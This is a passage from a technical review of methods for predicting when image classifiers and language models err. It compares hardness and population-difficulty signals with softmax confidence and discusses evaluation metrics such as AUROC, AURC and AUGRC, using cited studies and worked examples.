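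Some evidence suggests that methods matter for ordinary programs. According to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), van der Meulen and Revilla studied thousands of programs submitted to a programming contest website and found that programmers make different faults in different languages. The same survey describes later work by Salako and Strigini, who questioned the assumption that programs are independent draws from a population. This assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, because many of them are trained on the same photographs or text and start with parameters from the same earlier model.

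### Image classifiers under corruption

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, applied this theory to neural networks. They argue that a network's "design choices" come from its architecture, data and training method instead of a human programmer. Varying these might give networks different difficulty functions, so that they share fewer failures. They also say that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures, which overstates the theory. The functions can differ and still have a positive covariance, for example if the same inputs are hard for both methods but harder for one.

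ImageNet classifiers were tested on photographs with four kinds of damage: plasma patterns, checkerboards, water drops and lines drawn across the image. The table gives the accuracy (%) of five networks on undamaged photographs and on photographs with lines.

| Network | Type | Undamaged | With lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 75.9 | 35.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional | 82.9 | 51.9 |
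| Swin-tiny | Transformer | 81.3 | 55.3 |
| ViT-base | Transformer | 80.9 | 61.3 |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | 83.3 | 64.1 |

ResNeXt-101 was two points more accurate than ViT-base on undamaged photographs but more than nine points less accurate on photographs damaged with lines. Swin-tiny, which has about a third as many parameters as ResNeXt-101, was also more accurate than ResNeXt-101 on the damaged photographs. Rosales and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture matters more for resilience than its size or its accuracy on undamaged photographs. This suggests that how hard a damaged photograph is to classify depends partly on the type of network.

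However, accuracy does not show which images each network gets wrong. ResNeXt-101 failed on 48.1% of the photographs with lines and ViT-base on 38.7%. If these failures were independent, both networks would fail on 18.6% of the photographs, but the accuracies allow any overlap from zero to 38.7%. At zero, the networks would share no errors, so difficulty for one would not indicate errors by the other. At 38.7%, ResNeXt-101 would fail on every photograph that ViT-base got wrong. Rosales and colleagues did not estimate the difficulty functions or count the photographs that both networks got wrong.

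Rosales and colleagues combined 14 networks into all 364 possible groups of three. Under majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. Averaging the logits worked better. A group can lose accuracy because two weak members outvote a strong one, so the voting result doesn't show that the networks share most of their failures. Rosales and colleagues also note that a good network may gain nothing from being combined with a weaker one. In a separate test, they combined 11 networks taken from a single larger network with shared parameters, which improved accuracy by less than 0.04%. Networks this closely related probably fail on many of the same images.

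Counting the inputs that every model misses would measure the overlap directly. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, review such a measure, called coverage of errors:

$$\text{Cov} = 1 - \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_N|}{|S|}$$

Here S is the set of test inputs and Eᵢ is the set that model i gets wrong. No voting rule can be right more often than the coverage, because a vote can only choose an answer that some model gave. With two models, one minus the coverage is the rate at which both fail. Subtracting the product of their separate error rates from that rate estimates the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. Rosales and colleagues could have calculated this estimate from predictions they already had.

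### Population difficulty for language models

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues tested eight language models, each with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they measured a problem's population difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. Including the model's own answers would have raised the difficulty scores of the problems it missed.

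They then tested which signals from a single model tracked this difficulty. Answer instability required the most computation. They used another prompt to rewrite each problem in seven ways that should not change the answer, for example by reordering the conditions or translating the text into Chinese. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and instability is the share of pairs that do not match. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B gave one answer twice, another answer three times and no usable answer twice. Only 1 + 3 = 4 pairs matched, so the instability was 17/21, or 0.81. Qwen3-8B had solved the original version, but six of the eight models had failed.

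The other signals were semantic entropy (how much the model's answers vary over repeated attempts at the same problem), solution length, and token entropy (the model's average uncertainty about the next token over the whole solution). The table gives their average rank correlations with population difficulty.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer instability | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
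| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 |

One model's instability therefore moderately predicts how other models will do on the same problem, so the models' failures are related. Solution length predicted this about as well, and measuring it doesn't require rewriting the problems. On tests of reading, logic and general knowledge, the correlation for instability was lower, from 0.24 to 0.48, but positive in all nine combinations of model and test.

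The comparison with token entropy needs some caution because the averages for instability and semantic entropy come from four models on each collection, while those for length and token entropy come from all eight. Token entropy also includes every word of the reasoning and formatting, whereas MSP concerns only the classifier's answer, so token entropy's weak correlation with difficulty is little evidence about how MSP would perform.

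Bao and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty scores are stable. When they split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 on HARP and 0.85 on E2H-AMC. That split was fairly favourable, as the median across all 35 possible splits was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. Even in the worst split, the two groups' scores agreed more closely with each other than the full group's scores did with human difficulty ratings.

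Some of the disagreement between the halves is sampling noise. In the worked example with difficulties of 0.01 and 0.5, all models come from one population, yet two groups of four would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.72. Lucky guesses on HARP's multiple-choice questions add more noise. A low correlation between halves is therefore weak evidence that different inputs are hard for different models. A high correlation may overstate how much unrelated models agree on difficulty, since the eight models included two versions of Gemma and two models based on Llama.

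### Tracking difficulty is different from finding errors

These correlations show how well signals track population difficulty. Bao and colleagues did not test whether difficulty is better than confidence at finding a model's errors. Tracking difficulty can even harm fault detection, because a high score on a hard problem that the model has solved is a false alarm. Among problems that the model under study had solved, instability still had a correlation of 0.42 with population difficulty on HARP and 0.55 on E2H-AMC. Bao and colleagues see this as evidence that instability contains information about difficulty beyond the model's own correctness.

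Population difficulty can also miss an error. Qwen3-8B got one HARP problem wrong that the other seven models solved. It gave the same correct answer to all seven rewritten versions, so neither difficulty nor instability predicted the original mistake.

Another part of the study comes closer to the test that fault detection needs. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 problems from E2H-AMC and 200 questions from MMLU into four bands of difficulty, then measured the accuracy of GPT-5.4, which was not one of the eight reference models. Converting the published accuracies into counts gives this table:

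| Band | E2H-AMC problems | Missed by GPT-5.4 | MMLU questions | Missed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Hard | 35 | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Easy | 37 | 3 | 49 | 4 |
| Easiest | 95 | 6 | 121 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 missed 21% of the E2H-AMC problems but 67% of those in the hardest band, where two much smaller models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B, had failed on every problem. Ranking problems by band alone predicts GPT-5.4's errors with an AUROC of 0.82 on E2H-AMC and 0.84 on MMLU. This assumes that GPT-5.4's own answers were not used to set the bands, and the figures are based on only 42 and 16 errors, respectively. They suggest that much of the difficulty smaller models have with these problems carries over to a stronger model. But GPT-5.4 also missed six E2H-AMC problems that both smaller models had solved, and the study gives no AUROC for its confidence on the same problems.

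### Testing difficulty against confidence

That missing figure would settle the point. To get it, a researcher would estimate population difficulty without the tested model, then compare it with that model's confidence as a predictor of its errors on the same inputs. Repeating the test with each model left out in turn would show whether the result depends on the choice of model. The reference group should also exclude close relatives of the tested model, such as those with shared parameters, or the difficulty scores will partly reflect that model's own weaknesses. Fitting a predictor that combines difficulty and confidence on separate data would then show whether difficulty adds anything once confidence is known.

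The labels also need to be accurate. If a correct prediction were scored as an error because the label was wrong, population difficulty would appear to have predicted that error, and the model's justified confidence would appear misplaced.

A poor result for difficulty would be more conclusive than a good one. If population difficulty, which uses the true labels, predicts errors worse than confidence even with a large and varied reference group, a label-free estimate of it is unlikely to do better. Confidence would then be the better signal unless the hardness score was specific to the classifier. If difficulty predicts errors better, someone still has to estimate it without labels. Disagreement among the reference models is an obvious substitute, but if most of them make the same mistake on a hard input, their agreement would make it look easy. This can happen when θ(x) is above 0.5. Eckhardt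 and Lee show that on those inputs, adding more programs makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong.

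## Whether reported gains over confidence survive a fair comparison

A new signal can appear to predict errors better than confidence because of how researchers run the test. The signal may have information that the confidence score lacks, the confidence score may be weaker than it needs to be, or the test may contain too few errors to tell the two apart. The choice of summary metric can also change which signal ranks higher.

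### Information that only one signal has

The most damaging flaw is computing hardness using the test input's true label. This can make a score look perfect, but a deployed system couldn't compute it because it wouldn't have the label. A fair test computes every score exactly as a deployed system would.

A subtler advantage is that a hardness predictor may learn from hundreds of labelled errors, while MSP learns from none, so any gain may come from the labels. Training a logistic regression on the same labels with MSP as its only input does not remove this advantage, because it rescales the score but normally keeps the predictions in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. The baseline needs several quantities from the output, such as all the logits, before training can improve its ranking. Srinivasan and Nordström included a baseline of this kind for VGGT, and their probe still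 outperformed it by a wide margin.

The training errors should also come from different conditions than the test errors. Kalita and Singh got a large gain on noisy images only when they had trained their combined score on noise.

### A weakened confidence score

Some comparisons leave out MSP, as the original SelfChecker study and its 2024 replication did. Others include it but lose information to rounding, which Jaeger and colleagues found can make MSP much worse at ranking errors. MSP is usually stored in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, so with two classes, any logit margin above about 17 gives an MSP of exactly 1. Predictions with margins of 18 and 30 then tie, although the first is probably more likely to be wrong.

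Rounding affects accurate networks most because their margins are large. For a transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it affected 82% of the test images. MSP had an AUROC of 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic, a difference about three times the largest gain Shin and Kim reported for CANARY. A second signal could therefore produce a large gain over the rounded score just by breaking ties. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, although rounding had little effect on the convolutional networks in their study.

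### How many errors a test needs

An accurate classifier leaves few errors to test on. In Kalita and Singh's test on confident predictions, a typical run had about 600 images and 15 errors. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on such a run has a standard error of 0.07, so the true value could easily be 0.70 or 0.90. Even a hundred times as many correct predictions would leave the standard error at 0.07, because the small number of errors limits the precision. With the 708 errors in Gogulapati's test set, the standard error would be 0.01.

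The difference between two scores' AUROCs can usually be estimated more precisely than either AUROC alone, because the same unusual errors affect both. Researchers should therefore resample the test inputs and report an interval for the difference. Retraining with new random seeds is useful for other reasons, but it adds no new test images.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark because researchers in separate fields were testing similar detectors against different baselines. It uses six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and CIFAR-10. Some tests corrupt the images, for example by blurring them. Others use new varieties of a known class, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data, or entirely new classes.

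The benchmark's scores include maximum softmax probability (MSP), entropy and the largest logit. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times with different parts switched off at random and averages the results. ConfidNet, which also appeared in the SelfChecker study, is the closest of these methods to a hardness predictor. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an option to abstain, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains it to produce a separate confidence value. For transformers, the benchmark also includes a feature distance.

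Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Their AURC scores for convolutional networks show how often each method did better than MSP in the 12 tests without new classes:

| Score | Tests with a lower AURC than MSP |
|---|---|
| MSP averaged over 50 dropout runs | 11 of 12 |
| ConfidNet | 5 of 12 |
| DeepGamblers | 3 of 12 |
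| DeVries and Taylor | 1 of 12 |

ConfidNet's wins were real but unreliable. On ordinary wildlife photographs its AURC was 0.143, more than twice MSP's 0.062.

The first row weakens the main conclusion because Jaeger and colleagues also count averaged MSP as a softmax baseline. Their conclusion therefore does not mean that one run of the network is always enough. Averaging was less dependable with transformers, where it beat a single run on five of the six unshifted tests but lost on all four tests with new varieties of known classes. The benchmark also does not include a model that estimates hardness from the pixels alone, so the results do not rule out a gain from such a model.

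### Classifiers with different accuracy

Some methods change the classifier as well as the score, which makes AUROC misleading. A training method that adds many easily detected errors can raise the AUROC while making the system worse. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than averaged MSP, but dropout made the classifier used with averaged MSP more accurate, and that system had the lower (better) AURC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score detects errors.

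AURC has the opposite problem when comparing how well signals find errors, because a more accurate classifier can make its detector look good. Excess AURC is meant to correct this but does so only partly. In the six-prediction example from the first section, duplicating each error leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but raises the excess AURC from 0.097 to 0.129.

Traub and colleagues proposed a replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Where the AURC uses the error rate among accepted predictions, the AUGRC uses the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. For a classifier with accuracy a,

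$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The second term is the lowest AUGRC possible at that accuracy, and the first is the penalty for imperfect ranking. Gogulapati's network has an AUGRC of about 0.0076 with MSP, which means the system accepts about 7.6 wrong labels per 1,000 photographs, averaged over all thresholds. Perfect ranking would reduce this to 2.5.

The AUGRC also removes the AURC's heavy penalty on the most confident errors. With six predictions, moving an error from second to first place adds 0.167 to the AURC, while moving one from sixth to fifth adds 0.033. Either move adds 0.028 to the AUGRC. This matters when labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than dropout entropy, but a worse AURC. A few confident errors caused the worse AURC, and Traub and colleagues found that those images were ambiguous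 or mislabelled.

The AUGRC still combines accuracy and ranking. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.0084. The second system leaves fewer errors undetected, but its signal is worse at separating errors from correct predictions. A fair comparison of signals holds the classifier and test inputs fixed, in which case AUGRC and AUROC rank the signals in the same order. Shin and Kim held both fixed, so their use of excess AURC does not explain CANARY's gains, which also appear in AUROC.

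When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated the FD-Shifts results with AUGRC, the top three of the 13 scores changed on five of the six data sets. The broader finding that no score consistently beat MSP still held, though dropout improved MSP in most tests.

Newer work mostly agrees, but much of it repeats the older evidence. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a 2023 study for its claim that MSP is the best score across many data sets and networks. The new tests from 2026 are narrower than FD-Shifts. Consistency and feature distance did no better than confidence on clean images, and CANARY's small gains were mainly on shifted images.

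### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Many detectors are designed to recognize inputs unlike the training data, and researchers often grade them on that task instead of on finding errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* why results on the two tasks can differ. A network may label an unfamiliar photograph correctly or mislabel a familiar one. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is also unclear. For example, one CIFAR-10 network still labelled more than 80% of photographs correctly after a moderate increase in brightness.

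Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs by using the known answers about which images were unfamiliar. They tested it with two network designs on 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images from classes the network did not know should have favoured the detector, because every label the network gave them was wrong. Even then, the detector's median recall for errors was below 0.93, and it generally did worse on altered images.

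Recall in such a test depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network mislabels 70 of 1,000 familiar photographs, and the test adds 1,000 photographs from unknown classes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs catches 1,000 of the 1,070 errors, or 93%. If the test adds only 100 unfamiliar photographs, the detector catches 100 of 170, or 59%. In both cases it misses all 70 errors on familiar photographs, many of which a good hardness score should find. The detector can also raise many false alarms. If the network labels 80% of 1,000 brightened photographs correctly, rejecting them all discards 800 correct answers.

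Guérin and colleagues then ranked six real monitors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, encloses the training features in boxes and flags anything outside them. It caught a clearly larger share of errors than the others but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar inputs. The other five used the thresholds that gave the best possible F1 score, so their results show what they could achieve with ideal tuning. The FD-Shifts results show a similar pattern. Scores designed for unfamiliar inputs did best on very different new classes but usually did worse than softmax scores on milder shifts.

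Networks have changed since 2022, and the ranking of detectors may have changed with them. But detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different tasks for any network, so a paper that reports only how well its signal detects unfamiliar inputs has not shown that the signal finds faults.

### Testing inputs with equal confidence

A hardness score is redundant if it does not change the chance of an error among inputs with the same confidence. An overall AUROC cannot test this. Take 1,000 inputs that receive only two levels of confidence:

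| Confidence | Errors | Correct predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |
| Low | 80 | 120 | 40% |

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, 80 of them at low confidence, and 900 correct predictions, 780 of them at high confidence. A hardness score labels every low-confidence input hard and every high-confidence input easy. Of the 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one error and one correct prediction, the score ranks 80 × 780 = 62,400 correctly. In another 25,200 pairs, both inputs are in the same confidence group, so they tie and count as half. The AUROC is therefore (62,400 + 12,600)/90,000 = 0.83. Within each group it is 0.5, so the score adds nothing to the confidence grouping.

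Suppose a different score flags half the errors and a tenth of the correct predictions in each group. Its AUROC is only 0.70 overall, but it is also 0.70 within each group. Combining it with confidence raises the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89, so this score is the useful one even though its own AUROC is lower than the first score's.

Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers have to group similar ones. If a group is too wide, confidence can still predict errors within it. For example, a group may include MSPs of 0.91 and 0.999, and a score that merely repeats MSP will then seem to help. Groups that are too narrow contain too few errors for a reliable comparison. One safeguard is to also report the AUROC of confidence within each group, as Srinivasan and Nordström did. The grouping should also use the strongest score available from the output, since a signal may improve on MSP merely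 by recovering information from the other logits.

A second test checks whether a system can use the extra information. The researcher fits one model with confidence alone and another with confidence and hardness, using the same labelled errors for both, then compares them on held-out inputs. This step matters because adding a signal can make the ranking worse, as it did with Gogulapati's combined score.

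### A test at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran the second test on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

The extra signal, enrichment, was calculated from heatmaps of the areas that influenced each decision. It is the share of the heatmap inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the heatmap, enrichment is 1.6. A low value suggests that the network relied on something outside the chest. The same design would work for a hardness measure, although enrichment is not one.

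Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong, so the researchers had plenty of errors to study. They fitted two logistic regressions on the same half of the NIH test patients. The first used the margin from the decision threshold and the agreement between outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. The second used both of these and enrichment. The table shows how much adding enrichment changed the AUROC on other data.

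| Network | NIH, other patients | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site. This is more informative than finding no significant gain, because it limits how large a missed benefit could be.

For reported findings, enrichment was only weakly correlated with the confidence margin (at most 0.15 in either direction), but it was also only weakly related to errors. A low correlation with confidence is therefore not evidence that a signal will help predict errors.

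The relationship between enrichment and errors also differed between hospitals. For the convolutional network, enrichment had a small negative weight in the combined score at NIH, but a positive weight when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the score on Hanoi data. Enrichment alone had an AUROC of 0.618 in Hanoi, but the median within individual findings was only 0.53. Much of the apparent signal therefore came from differences between findings, just as the first hardness score in the worked example gets its AUROC from differences between confidence groups.

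The result was better for findings the networks had missed. After refitting with local labels, enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after the planned test, and they suggest using local labels to adjust thresholds and confidence scores instead. Some apparent errors at NIH may also be labeling mistakes, because software extracted the labels from written reports.

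### The cost of catching another error

A designer who can check only some predictions needs to know how many errors each method catches for the same number of alarms. In Hanoi, the convolutional network reported 1,160 findings, of which 656 were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins would have removed about 412 of the wrong findings, compared with about 364 for keeping the half with the highest enrichment.

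A gain in AUROC may not help at the number of alarms a system can afford. In the worked example, the useful hardness score raises the AUROC by 0.06, but its benefit varies:

| Alarms | Errors caught with confidence | Errors caught with both signals |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 21 | 40 |
| 200 | 80 | 80 |
| 288 | 82 | 90 |

With 200 alarms, both methods flag the whole low-confidence group, so the second signal catches no more errors.

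A signal's computation per additional error is the extra computation it needs divided by the number of additional errors it catches. With 1,000 alarms, MSP catches 425 of the 708 errors in Gogulapati's test set. A hypothetical signal that needs six extra runs per photograph and catches 445 errors would use 60,000 extra runs to catch 20 more errors, or 3,000 runs per additional error.

The designer could instead send more photographs to a person. Raising the number of MSP alarms from 1,000 to 3,000 catches another 240 errors, or about one for every eight extra checks. The second signal would be worthwhile if 3,000 runs of the network cost less than the 2,000 extra checks. That is plausible when a radiologist does the checking, but much less plausible when the alternative is a slightly larger network.

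The same calculation works for other resources, such as storage for neighbour methods or labelled errors for a hardness predictor. A designer can save computation by running the second signal only on predictions near the confidence threshold. If 2,000 photographs were enough to find the same 20 errors, the number of runs per error would fall from 3,000 to 600. However, the system would then never apply the second signal to its most confident mistakes.
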